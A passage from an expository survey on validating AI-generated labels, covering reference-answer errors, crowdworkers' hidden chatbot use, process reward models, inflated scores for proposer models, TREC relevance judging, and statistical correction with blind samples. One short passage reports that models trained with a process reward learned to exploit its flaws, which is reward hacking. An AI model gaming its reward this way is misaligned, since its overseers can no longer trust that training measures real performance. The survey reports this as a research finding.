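Chandra and colleagues describe this second look only for problems the model seemed to have failed. If a specialist and the model had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look again. Such matches should be rare when answers are hard to guess, but some specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so their answers were not always independent of the models.

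A faulty answer key lowers the measured accuracy of a good model. Suppose a model gets 98% of answers right, the key is right 90% of the time, and the model's wrong answers never match the key's. The model will score about 88%. When Brunello and colleagues retested models on the corrected FOLIO, the score of Google's Gemma 4 rose from 50.9% to 74.2%. The models also received a corrected list of symbols, which may explain part of the gain.

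Measured undercorrection rates have the same problem. A checker who had accepted the model's correct answer to one of those physics problems would have been recorded as missing an error.

### Correcting people's labels on subjective tasks

With emotions or moral values, there is no calculation to redo. Chochlakis and colleagues, whose method flags labels that a model fails to copy, had eleven colleagues judge whether labels for the emotions in short texts were reasonable, without knowing what the model had done. With GPT-4o mini, the results were:

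| | Judged reasonable | Judged unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Model kept the label | 60 | 20 |
| Model changed the label | 21 | 31 |

People preferred the model's changed label to the original more often than chance would predict, 49 times to 16. But when GPT-4 labelled texts without seeing the original label, people preferred its label 28 times and the original 32 times. The model seems to have been useful for editing human labels, but no better than people at labelling texts from scratch.

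However, when the model changed a label, people considered the original reasonable 40% of the time. The model also kept roughly 95% of the labels in this dataset, and people found a quarter of those unreasonable, so the method would catch only about one in ten of the labels that people object to.

Chochlakis and colleagues also trained smaller models on the corrected labels. When they corrected both the training and the test labels, F1 rose from 0.689 to 0.692 on one dataset and from 0.652 to 0.653 on another. When they corrected only the training labels, F1 fell to 0.680 and 0.642. The tiny gains may therefore mean only that the new test labels were easier to predict.

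A more serious objection is that the method could erase legitimate readings. A preference of 49 to 16 is a majority vote, which a rare but defensible reading would usually lose. The judges were all students or researchers aged 20 to 28, so they may have shared blind spots. In a test with slurs that LGBTQ people have reclaimed, the models were better at reproducing judgements made as if an outsider had written the text than judgements made as if a member of the group had.

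Chochlakis and colleagues acknowledge that someone could fill the prompt with labels from one group and then cite the model's rejections as a reason to exclude another group's labels. They argue that a rejection is valid only if the examples in the prompt reflect the same perspective as the label under review. They also suggest showing the text to the original annotator again later, instead of always adopting the model's label. The annotator can then correct a mistake or keep an unusual reading.

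### Are blind labels still human?

Researchers often buy blind labels from crowdworkers, who can consult a chatbot without telling anyone.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that crowdworkers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of summaries of medical abstracts. The sample was small, with 46 summaries by 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries, and the lower estimate comes from a strict threshold and the higher from a lenient one. They also recorded keystrokes to check the classifier. People had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked none of these as machine-written.

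In a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) put the figure at around 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to use one, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

More recent figures vary by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of model use, mainly in what people copied and pasted. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a model. They detected no use in a separate Prolific group that they had asked not to use AI. When they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, they suspected fewer participants (at least 27.5%), but 29.4% of responses were now very low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open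 question. These are rough estimates, because each group had about 50 people and Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used a model.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed a model had written. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to answer parts of the survey.

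All these studies are about written text, so they apply most directly to explanations. Short labels may be less tempting to outsource, but cheating on them would be harder to detect. A crowdworker could copy the ticket trace into a chatbot, read its answer and type "4". Xu and Malkin's main test would miss this, because it only detects people who both copy text out and paste outside text in.

When annotators secretly use a chatbot, models appear to agree with people more than they do. Suppose that a model agrees with unaided people on 70% of steps, but 30% of the supposedly blind labels come from a chatbot that agrees with the model on 95% of steps. The measured agreement will be 77.5%.

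Paying people for labels no longer guarantees a fully human baseline. To get one, a group can use labels collected before chatbots became common or have annotators work under supervision. Hiring experts is not enough, since specialists used AI tools for the physics problems.

### Who should prevail in a disagreement?

Suppose a model labels 95% of items correctly, a person who can't see the model's labels gets 90% right, and their mistakes are independent. If each item has only two possible labels, they will disagree on 14% of the items. The model will be right in 68% of these disagreements and the person in the other 32%.

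Always siding with the model gives 95% accuracy, the same as using the model alone, and always siding with the person gives 90%. A second expert who decides only the disagreements beats both if she is right on more than 68% of them. If she is right on 90%, the final accuracy is about 98%. Disagreements tend to fall on hard items, so her accuracy on ordinary items isn't a good guide to her accuracy on disagreements.

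When an external check is available, it should overrule all three. A calculator can confirm that 12 × 8 is 96, and the checker can look up the passage for a claim about a document. Running a program can prove that it fails, but passing the tests is weaker evidence that it works, because a wrong repair can pass every available test.

Formal proof is the strictest check of this kind. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* is a benchmark of 68 open problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so no expert has to judge whether the argument is sound.

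Someone still has to translate the conjecture into Lean correctly. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers on 372 mathematical problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% came with complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The high error rates in FOLIO and MALLS show how easily such a translation can go wrong. The computer's check should settle whether the proof is valid, and a person who understands the original problem should decide whether it proves the right statement.

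If two annotators disagree because they read a definition differently, the people running the project should clarify the definition and relabel the affected traces. Choosing one annotator's label for a single trace would leave the same confusion in the labels of the others.

When the definition is clear but the judgement takes expertise, a second expert should decide, ideally before seeing either label and without learning which one came from a model. For First Proof (2026), a test of AI on research mathematics, thirty experts met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade anonymised solutions.

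A second model is a less reliable judge because it may share the first one's mistakes or have learned the disputed label. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that one model agreed with 78% of the labels the audit had identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. The first model may have seen those labels in training.

If a label records a particular reader's impression of a text, that reader should get a chance to correct any slip and then decide the final label. When people disagree about a label, sometimes both answers should be kept. Brunello and colleagues marked ambiguous sentences separately from wrong formulas, because a sentence with two defensible readings can have two correct translations. If a dataset keeps only one of them, the other will be counted as a mistake.

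## Can checked labels be used to train and test models?

Checked labels are safer for training than for testing. A model can learn well from a training set that contains many wrong labels, but the same errors in a test set can make a worse model score higher than a better one, especially if the worse model proposed the labels.

### Three sources of step labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Researchers use the scores to locate errors, pick the best of several solutions, or reward another model during training. For the ticket trace, a good process reward model would give step 3 a low score. Training such a model requires many labelled steps, and the labels can come from people, sampling or a language model's judgement.

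PRM800K is a public collection of labels made by people, who followed detailed instructions to label solutions to problems from a single mathematics dataset. Such labels are good but expensive.

Math-Shepherd, another public collection, avoids human labelling by using only the final answer. A model continues the solution several times from each step, and a program checks how many continuations reach the known answer. In one common version, the model writes eight continuations, and the step counts as correct if at least one of them reaches the answer. If a single continuation from step 3 of the ticket trace corrects twelve eights to 96 and finishes with £72, step 3 gets the label "correct". A sound step in a very hard problem can get the label "incorrect" because none of the model's continuations reaches the answer.

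If each continuation independently succeeds with probability *p*, the step gets the label "correct" with probability

$$1-(1-p)^8.$$

If the model succeeds from a step one time in ten (*p* = 0.1), that step would pass 57% of the time and fail 43% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The label depends on what the model can do next, which is only indirectly related to whether the step is correct.

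The third method is to have a language model read the solution and judge each step. This produces the kind of pseudo-labels that people check elsewhere.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the three sources in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained the same small model on each source and used two tests. One was ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. The ProcessBench score is also called F1, but here it is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. In the other test, Best-of-8, the process reward model picks one of eight solutions, and the score is the percentage of picks with the right final answer.

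| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Sampling | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Sampling (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

On ProcessBench, the human labels gave the best result, although they were the smallest set. The judge and the sampling method labelled the same 860,000 solutions, so the 6-point gap between them comes from the labels. The human labels cover different solutions, so their lead is harder to interpret. People also labelled ProcessBench, perhaps following conventions similar to those in PRM800K.

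Results differed between easy and hard problems, which the average doesn't show. On school mathematics, the larger sampled set gave a score of 74.0, compared with 68.2 for people's labels. On the hardest problems, the model trained on Math-Shepherd passed nearly every solution, so it recognised 95% of the error-free ones but located only 4% of the errors.

Sampling ranks first in the Best-of-8 column, but the differences are small, and a simple majority vote among the eight answers did better than all four models, at 66.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change of order to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. Best-of-8 and sampling both count such solutions as successes because they depend on the final answer, so a model that correctly identifies the faulty step gets no credit for it in Best-of-8.

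The researchers then combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the judge and the sampling method agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A model trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the sampled labels. The final version, trained on a larger filtered set, scored 73.5 on the same test, compared with 61.2 for the judge that had helped label its training data. The filter had evidently removed many wrong labels, although the new model also had the advantage of starting from one specialised in mathematics.

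All of these models are small by current standards. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench without training for the task, so a current model would probably provide much better labels than the judge in this comparison.

### Training with noisy labels or none

Later work has made training less dependent on clean labels. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that sampling tends to place the first error too early when the model rarely solves the problem, because the model's continuations fail even from sound steps. With a strong model, sampling tends to place the error too late, because the model repairs the first mistakes and fails only after several have accumulated. The researchers therefore trained on problems that the labelling model usually solved, and used graded labels instead of firm ones for the steps just before the supposed error. These changes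 raised the ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model read each successful continuation and disregarded those that explicitly corrected the step being labelled. A continuation that fixed the multiplication in the ticket trace would no longer count in favour of step 3. Disregarding these continuations raised the accuracy of sampled labels, measured against people's labels, from between 61% and 67% to between 67% and 71%.

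So about three in ten labels were still wrong. The researchers trained a model on such labels, replaced a label with the model's own score wherever the two differed strongly, and trained again. The ProcessBench score was 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after the correction and 57.4 after the repeated training. The final score is close to the one for PRM800K in the earlier comparison but well below the 73.5 from the filtered set, so cleaner labels still help.

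Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used neither step labels nor final answers. They inserted a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measured how probable a language model found these signs. The score for the claim that step *j* is the first wrong one is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+,$$

where the first term is for a minus after step *j* and the sum is for a plus after every earlier step. For the ticket trace, the claim "step 3" scores well if the model expects two pluses and then a minus. The researchers scored several solutions in one prompt, so that earlier ones served as examples for later ones, and trained a process reward model to prefer high-scoring claims.

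The unsupervised model's four ProcessBench scores average about 48, compared with 37 when the original language model scored each solution separately. In Best-of-8 it scored 60.1, and a model of the same design trained on human labels scored 60.0. Gadetsky and colleagues also used both as rewards for training other models. One model trained with the human-labelled version learned to exploit flaws in the reward within 50 rounds of training. With the unsupervised version, the two mathematics models they tried did not do this, though a general model eventually did. The researchers have not fully explained the difference.

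These projects didn't use people to label their training data. The researchers still needed ProcessBench, where people had marked the errors, and problems with known answers to test their methods.

### Why training tolerates more errors

Suppose 1,000 similar steps are all correct, but 200 of them, chosen at random, have the label "incorrect". A model that can't tell the 200 from the rest will do best in training by giving every step an 80% probability of being correct. With a cut-off at 50%, it classifies all 1,000 steps correctly. If the researchers tested the model against the same labels, it would score 80%, because the 200 wrong labels would count as its errors.

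In training, the 800 right labels outweigh the 200 wrong ones, but when the same labels are used in a test, a model that answers correctly loses a point for each wrong label. Wrong labels can still be a problem in training, because a model can memorise them individually instead of learning the general pattern. Ding and colleagues report that this happens quickly with sampled labels.

Wrong labels do not cancel out when they follow a pattern. If every label in a set marks a correct calculation that uses a wrong figure as the first error, a model trained on the set will learn to choose step 4 of the ticket trace. Checking may not remove these errors, because the ones that remain are those checkers found convincing. In the emissions experiment, for example, most people missed values that broke the definitions. A checked set with few errors could therefore still teach a model the wrong rule.

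Researchers can find such a problem by testing the trained model on reliable labels. If the test labels have the same fault as the training labels, the model will appear to be right.

### When the proposer takes the test

Suppose that a model proposes labels, people check them, and the researchers then score the model's original labels against the result. Every label that the checkers accepted is a match, and every label they overwrote is a mismatch. The model's "accuracy" is therefore the acceptance rate. With accuracy *a*, undercorrection rate *u* and overcorrection rate *o*, it equals

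$$a(1-o) + (1-a)u.$$

The second term is the credit that the model receives for errors its checkers missed.

If a proposer labels 100 steps as right or wrong and 80 of its labels are correct, checkers who fix 10 of its 20 errors and make none of their own will leave 10 wrong labels in the finished set. The proposer would score 90% against that set, rather than its true 80%, because it matches all 90 labels the checkers accepted, including the 10 wrong ones.

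A rival model is 85% accurate, and its errors are independent of the proposer's. It matches 85% of the 90 correct reference labels, or 76.5. It also matches 15% of the 10 incorrect ones, or 1.5, because with only two possible labels, the rival and the reference agree whenever both are wrong. The rival scores 78% in total, 12 points below the proposer, even though it is the more accurate model.

The number of wrong labels is not enough to explain this result. Suppose that people had labelled the steps blind and also got 90% right, with errors independent of both models:

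| | True accuracy | Score on checked labels | Score on blind labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 80% | 90% | 74% |
| Rival | 85% | 78% | 78% |

Both reference sets contain 10 wrong labels. The blind set lowers both scores but ranks the models correctly. In the checked set, the proposer made all 10 errors.

Even a perfect model would only tie with the proposer here, since it would disagree with the 10 wrong labels and score 90%. If checkers missed more than half of the proposer's errors, the proposer would outscore a perfect model. The 85% rival would score higher than the proposer only if checkers caught more than 85% of the proposer's errors. GPT-4's F1 jumped when crowdworkers had seen its theme tags, which suggests that the inflation can be large in practice. A sample of blind labels can correct such estimates, but the score on the checked set alone is not enough to determine the size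 of the correction.

### Related models

Leaving the proposer out of the test would not fully solve the problem, because other models may make the same mistakes. Suppose a related model is also 80% accurate, and half of its 20 errors are on steps the proposer also got wrong. If the checkers missed half of these 10 shared errors, the reference contains 5 of them. The related model matches the reference on those 5 and on 75 correct labels, so it scores 80%, while the rival that is 85% accurate scores 78%. If the related model's errors were independent of the proposer's, it would have scored 74%.

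Studies of search systems suggest that such relationships matter. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) had eight re-rankers (models that reorder search results by relevance) from three families label passages as relevant or not. They then used each one's labels to compare all eight. The re-rankers tended to rate their own rankings highest, then those of others in their family, then the rest.

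Models from different companies can also give similar labels. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's labels with people's labels on whether a cited passage supports a sentence. Meta's Llama 3.1 then labelled 537 cases in which the two disagreed. On the cases that people had labelled from scratch, Llama's agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the original person.

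This does not prove that the two models shared errors, because GPT-4o may have been right. A second person who relabelled the same cases also agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first person (51% against 31%). But this person's kappa with GPT-4o was only 0.29, about half of Llama's kappa with GPT-4o. Both models chose "partial support" for about half of the 537 cases, whereas the second person chose "full support" for half. The models' agreement seems to come partly from a shared tendency to choose the middle option, and not only from both being right.

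### Do reference errors affect all models alike?

Some benchmark builders argue that wrong reference answers do little harm when the goal is only to compare models. In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) released 57,750 engineering questions with reference answers that GPT-5 Mini wrote and no person had verified. They tested seven models on about a tenth of the questions, and three other models graded each response from 1 to 5 against the reference. GPT-5 had the highest average at 4.48, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 4.30.

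The researchers defend the ranking on the grounds that "systematic errors in reference answers affect all models equally". That is true in one case. If a share *e* of two-valued reference labels is wrong, and these errors are independent of a model with accuracy *b*, the model's expected score is

$$e + (1-2e)b.$$

As long as *e* is below one half, a more accurate model gets a higher expected score. In the blind column of the table above, for example, the gap between the models shrinks from 5 points to 4, but their order stays the same.

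In the checked column, the reference errors raise the proposer's score by 10 points and lower the rival's by 7. The defence fails in this column because the proposer made those errors and the rival did not. GPT-5 Mini was not among the seven models in the ERI test, but GPT-5 comes from the same company and may share some of its mistakes. GPT-5 may also be the best of the seven, and the ranking alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

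Naser and colleagues add that the models that wrote, answered and graded the questions "share no training pipeline". Yet OpenAI made the model that wrote the references, the winning model and one of the three graders. The other two graders came from Anthropic and Mistral, which each had a model in the test. The models' ranking stayed stable whichever grader the researchers used, which is some evidence against favouritism by a single grader. This stability doesn't rule out errors caused by faulty references, because all three graders used the same ones.

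Their remaining arguments rely on agreement among the three strongest models. All three scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions, which the researchers take as a sign that those references are sound. All three scored 3 or lower on only 1.7%, which the researchers call an upper bound on how many references contain invented facts. They reason that strong models would answer correctly and lose points for disagreeing with a bad reference. But if the strong models make the same mistake as GPT-5 Mini, they will score well and the bad reference will count as sound. The 1.7% therefore can't include these shared mistakes, which are the errors most likely to distort the ranking. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts validate a sample, which could find such errors.

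### Evidence from search evaluation

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards institute NIST, offers the most direct evidence of what happens to rankings when models replace or assist people. One of its 2024 tracks covered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for passages and writes an answer from them. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of labelling the passages that 77 entries had retrieved. Labels ranged from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for perfectly relevant.

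GPT-4o labelled passages for all 301 search topics. NIST's assessors worked under three conditions, each with different topics. In the first, they labelled everything themselves. In the second, they saw only passages that GPT-4o had not labelled irrelevant, without its labels. In the third, they saw passages filtered the same way, with GPT-4o's labels, which they could change.

The researchers then ranked the entries with each set of labels. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of entries the same way and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs. These are the results for a measure of how well each entry ordered its top 20 passages:

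| People's labels compared with GPT-4o's | Tau, averaged scores | Tau, single topics |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| Filtered passages, labels hidden | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Filtered passages, labels visible | 0.867 | 0.718 |

Upadhyay and colleagues averaged each entry's scores over all topics and found that GPT-4o's labels gave almost the same ranking as people's, whether or not the people had help. They conclude that automatic labels can replace manual ones for ranking entries this way, and that adding a human check has no obvious benefit.

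On single topics, agreement was higher when assessors had seen GPT-4o's labels. Anchoring could explain this, but so could the use of different topics. The filter may also have contributed, because assessors never saw the passages that GPT-4o called irrelevant and so could not disagree. Similarly, for citations in the same track, Thakur and colleagues found that people chose the same label as GPT-4o in 56% of cases when they worked from scratch and in 72% when they edited its labels, again on different topics.

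Clarke and Dietz (2024) object in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that the high overall correlation comes partly from easy comparisons between strong and weak entries. Among the top 20 entries, tau was only 0.51, so the two sets of labels put about a quarter of the pairs in a different order. This matters because researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. But close competitors are hard to rank with any labels, and people had labelled only 27 topics from scratch. Upadhyay and colleagues had no second group of assessors for the same topics, so nobody knows how closely rankings based on two groups' labels would have agreed.

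In a clearer case, Clarke's own team entered a system that deliberately used GPT-4o's relevance judgements to order its results. It ranked 5th according to the automatic labels and 28th according to people's. Systems may also get a similar advantage unintentionally, since *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that model judges were substantially biased towards rankers built on language models.

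The effect also depends on how researchers turn labels into scores. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of a Brazilian Portuguese search dataset, found that model labels erred towards "relevant". The labels were still adequate for comparing systems using two measures that reward placing relevant results near the top, but not using measures that only count how many of the first ten results are relevant.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used the labelling model. They reordered each entry's results by GPT-4o's labels and scored the new versions with those same labels. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, while people's labels put them between 0.68 and 0.72. Among the five best systems, tau fell to −0.40, meaning the two sets of labels ranked 7 of the 10 pairs in opposite orders. The exact order of these five means little because they were so similar, but GPT-4o's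 labels clearly inflated the scores.

According to people's labels, the reordering had consistently improved the systems. GPT-4o's labels could therefore be used to build better search systems, but no longer to measure how good those systems were. The simulation is an extreme case because nobody had corrected the labels. Checkers would have reduced the inflation only where they corrected GPT-4o's mistakes.

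## Which labels should people check?

A group that has 10,000 labelled reasoning steps but time to read only a few hundred must choose which to check. To repair the dataset, people should check the labels most likely to be wrong. To estimate how many labels are wrong, or to publish a result unaffected by the model's mistakes, they should label a random sample without seeing the model's labels. Checking the likely errors can't give that estimate by itself, because those steps aren't typical of the dataset.

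### Labels with low scores

In *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (2024), Wang, Kim and colleagues had a language model label each text and explain its choice. A program called a verifier then scored how likely each label was to be right, and people relabelled the texts with the lowest scores. The verifier used 150 features, of which 70 describe the text, 7 the label and 73 the explanation. According to a summary by Megagon Labs, a research lab involved in the study, the verifier identified wrong labels better than a baseline that used only the model's own probabilities.

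*ACT as Human* (2025) describes these three steps as typical of tools that combine models and people. The tools differ mainly in where the score comes from, which may be the labelling model's own probabilities, a second language model or a small classifier trained to predict errors. The paper also criticises such tools for aiming only at accurate labels, since the corrections that most improve accuracy may not be the ones that most improve a model trained on the data.

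A score can also show where people are not needed. In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) replaced half of one annotator's ratings in a code-summary task with a model's, choosing the items on which the model was most confident. Agreement among the raters did not change significantly. But each item had at least three raters, so the model supplied at most about a sixth of the ratings, and the effect of replacing so few would be hard to detect.

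If people check only the labels with low scores, they will miss errors that the model makes confidently. Suppose a model has misunderstood the rule for the first wrong step and always marks the step where the mistake affects the answer, as it did with step 4 of the ticket trace. It may give these labels a high probability and explain them well. A verifier could learn to recognise the pattern, but only from examples in which people had already caught it.

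Wang and colleagues also tested what to show the people who relabel. Some saw only the text, some also saw the model's label, and some saw the text, the label and the model's explanation. On pairs of sentences, people were most accurate when they saw the label and the explanation. On a second task, judging the stance of a text, the differences were not statistically significant. When the model was wrong, seeing its label made people less accurate, and adding the explanation made no difference.

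A good verifier creates a problem for the whole approach because it sends people the labels that are most often wrong. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, showing people an AI's reasoning and judgement raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, showing the AI's output helps only if the AI is wrong on fewer than about 48% of the items people see. A model might be wrong on 5% of all steps but on 60% of the steps the verifier scores lowest. Showing its labels would then help people on a random sample of steps but hurt them on the steps the verifier picked out, so the case for hiding the labels gets stronger as the verifier improves.

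### Labels on which models disagree

A group can run two models and have people check only where they differ, instead of scoring one model's labels. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used this method to transcribe entries from French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. If two models produced the same text for a field, such as a doctor's name or address, the system accepted it. Otherwise, a person saw both versions beside the scanned page, with the differing characters highlighted, and decided on the text. A second pair of models and a second person repeated the work, and a final reviewer settled the differences between the two results.

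On a test page with about 380 fields, the four models got between 4.4% and 14.1% of words wrong. After the first round of human decisions, the two results had error rates of 3.0% and 0.8%, and the final version had 0.3%. The 3.0% rate was higher partly because one person had accidentally left an entire entry blank, which the second round gave the reviewer a chance to notice. On a larger set of pages, the models in each pair agreed on more than 85% of the fields. But Yi had already discarded the columns where the models agreed least, keeping 60 of 210, so the finished dataset probably contains the easier material.

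The method assumes the models make mistakes independently. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of fields would then both be wrong on only 1%, and they would seldom produce the same wrong text. Yi's formula multiplies the error rates of all four models in this way, which gives at most 0.014 expected errors on the test page, but two errors remained.

In one of them, the printed name was "Taibout", broken across two lines after "Tai-". Both models in the first pair read the hyphen as a faded letter and wrote "Taitbout", so nobody checked the name. In the second pair, one model wrote "Taitbout" and the other "Taihout". The person who had to decide chose "Taitbout", so the two pairs' results matched and the reviewer never saw the field. Yi argues that showing people two conflicting versions reduces anchoring, because there is no single suggestion to accept. That is plausible, but Yi did not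 test it, and here both versions the person saw were wrong.

Step labels are more vulnerable to this problem than names. A name can be misspelt in many ways, but if a step is either right or wrong, two models that are both mistaken always agree. Suppose each of two models mislabels 10% of steps:

| | Independent errors | Half of each model's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the models disagree | 18% | 10% |
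| Steps on which both are wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Wrong labels among those accepted without a check | 1.2% | 5.6% |

In the right-hand column, half of each model's errors would remain even if the checkers were perfect, because people never see them. More than four times as many wrong labels get through in that column, yet the method looks better because the models agree more often and people have less to check. If a group switches to two newer models and agreement rises, that alone doesn't show whether the models have become more accurate or more alike.

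Yi had a person check 60 randomly chosen fields on which the models agreed, to look for shared errors. The person found none, but with a sample this size, an error rate of up to 4.9% is still plausible.

Agreement between models is more useful for choosing tasks. Ahmed and colleagues found, across ten annotation tasks in software engineering, that models agreed closely with people on the tasks where the models agreed closely with one another. A group could therefore run several models before hiring anyone, and expect to need people most on the tasks where the models differ. Ten tasks is a small sample, though, and a correlation across tasks doesn't show that any given label the models agree on is right.

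### Answering before seeing the model's label

In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) compared a model's labels with older human labels. They work at Duolingo, a language-learning company that needs to know which of its characters could plausibly say a given sentence. "My wife is smart", for example, suits an adult but not a child. The company had about 195,000 short texts with inconsistent labels. For the new dataset, the researchers chose texts so that the model disagreed with the old label on about two-thirds of them.

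One annotator per language then relabelled the chosen texts, and saw the model's output only after answering. A senior expert reviewed a random selection and some of the remaining disagreements, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

Measured against the new labels, the original annotators were rarely wrong when they marked an attribute as present. Precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes. But recall was often only about 0.5, so they had apparently often missed about half of the cases where an attribute was present. One missed case was an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the model had correctly labelled as suiting a vegetarian.

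The recall figures exaggerate how much people had overlooked, because the sample was chosen to include many disagreements and the guidelines had since changed. For example, the definition of "adult" now covered professional and financial responsibilities, so people had been right to omit some of the missing labels under the old rules.

Gao and colleagues did not compare their procedure with one that shows the model's label first, so the study doesn't show how much anchoring it prevented. They also had only one annotator per language, so they couldn't measure agreement between people. Having the annotator answer first can't reveal an error that the person and the model both make, and it takes as long as labelling from scratch. If blind labelling takes about 50% longer than correcting, as it did for Langner and colleagues, 400 blind labels take as long as 600 corrections. But the group can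 use the first answer as a blind label, whatever the annotator decides afterwards.

### Planted errors

A group that has measured its checkers' undercorrection rate with planted errors can use it to estimate how many of the model's errors remain. In the earlier example, the checkers left 16 of 50 planted errors uncorrected, a rate of 32%. Suppose the same people make 68 changes to the model's labels that a second reader confirms as real corrections. If they catch 68% of errors, the model made about 100, and about 32 remain. The plausible range for the undercorrection rate, 21% to 46%, gives an estimate of 18 to 58 remaining errors.

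This estimate is too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. The group can make the planted errors more realistic by reusing mistakes the model made on other traces that people found while labelling blind. The group should also include labels known to be right, because a checker who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

Planting wrong labels can also change the behaviour it measures. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the group adds 50 more wrong ones, the share of wrong labels people see rises from 5% to nearly 10%, which may make them more alert. People's standards can also drift during a task, which is another reason to scatter the planted items. In a dissertation study, Beck found that as annotators went on, they became slightly less likely to label statements as hateful or offensive.

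Planted errors measure how well people check labels, but they don't help find the model's mistakes. If nobody in the group has noticed a certain kind of error, nobody will think to plant it.

### Correcting the total with a random blind sample

A random sample includes the model's confident mistakes, and those it shares with other models, in proportion to how common they are. The group can then use the sample to correct a figure calculated from all the model's labels. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If *f* is the model's label (1 if it flags a step as wrong, 0 if not) and *y* is the human label, the corrected rate is

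$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j).$$

The first term is the model's rate on all *N* steps. The second is the average difference between the human and model labels on the *n* steps that people labelled.

Suppose the model flags 12% of 10,000 steps. People then label 400 further steps, drawn at random from the same source, without seeing the model's labels:

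| | People flag | People don't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| Model doesn't flag | 8 | 344 | 352 |
| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

The average difference is (36 − 48) / 400, or −3 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 12% − 3% = 9%.

The corrected rate matches the 9% from the 400 human labels alone because the model happened to flag 12% of steps in both sets. If it had flagged only 10% of the 10,000, the corrected rate would be 7%, because the 400 would contain a larger share of flagged steps than the larger set. The model labels on the larger set therefore help correct for an unlucky sample.

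The standard error shows how much this helps. It is the square root of the variance of the model's labels divided by *N*, plus the variance of the differences divided by *n*:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.07 - 0.03^2}{400}} \approx 0.0135.$$

The 0.07 is the share of steps on which people and the model differ (28 of 400). The standard error is 1.35 percentage points with the model labels included, compared with 1.43 for the 400 human labels alone. Adding all 10,000 model labels therefore reduces the standard error only about as much as adding 47 human labels would.

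The gain is small because the correction replaces uncertainty about how often people flag steps with uncertainty about how often they differ from the model, and the two are nearly the same size. People flagged 36 steps and differed from the model on 28. If both had flagged 36 steps, with 34 in common, and the model had flagged 9% of the large set, the standard error would have been 0.58 points. People alone would need about 2,500 labels to match that. If the original example had only 16 flags in common, the standard error would be 1.83 points, and the group would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model.

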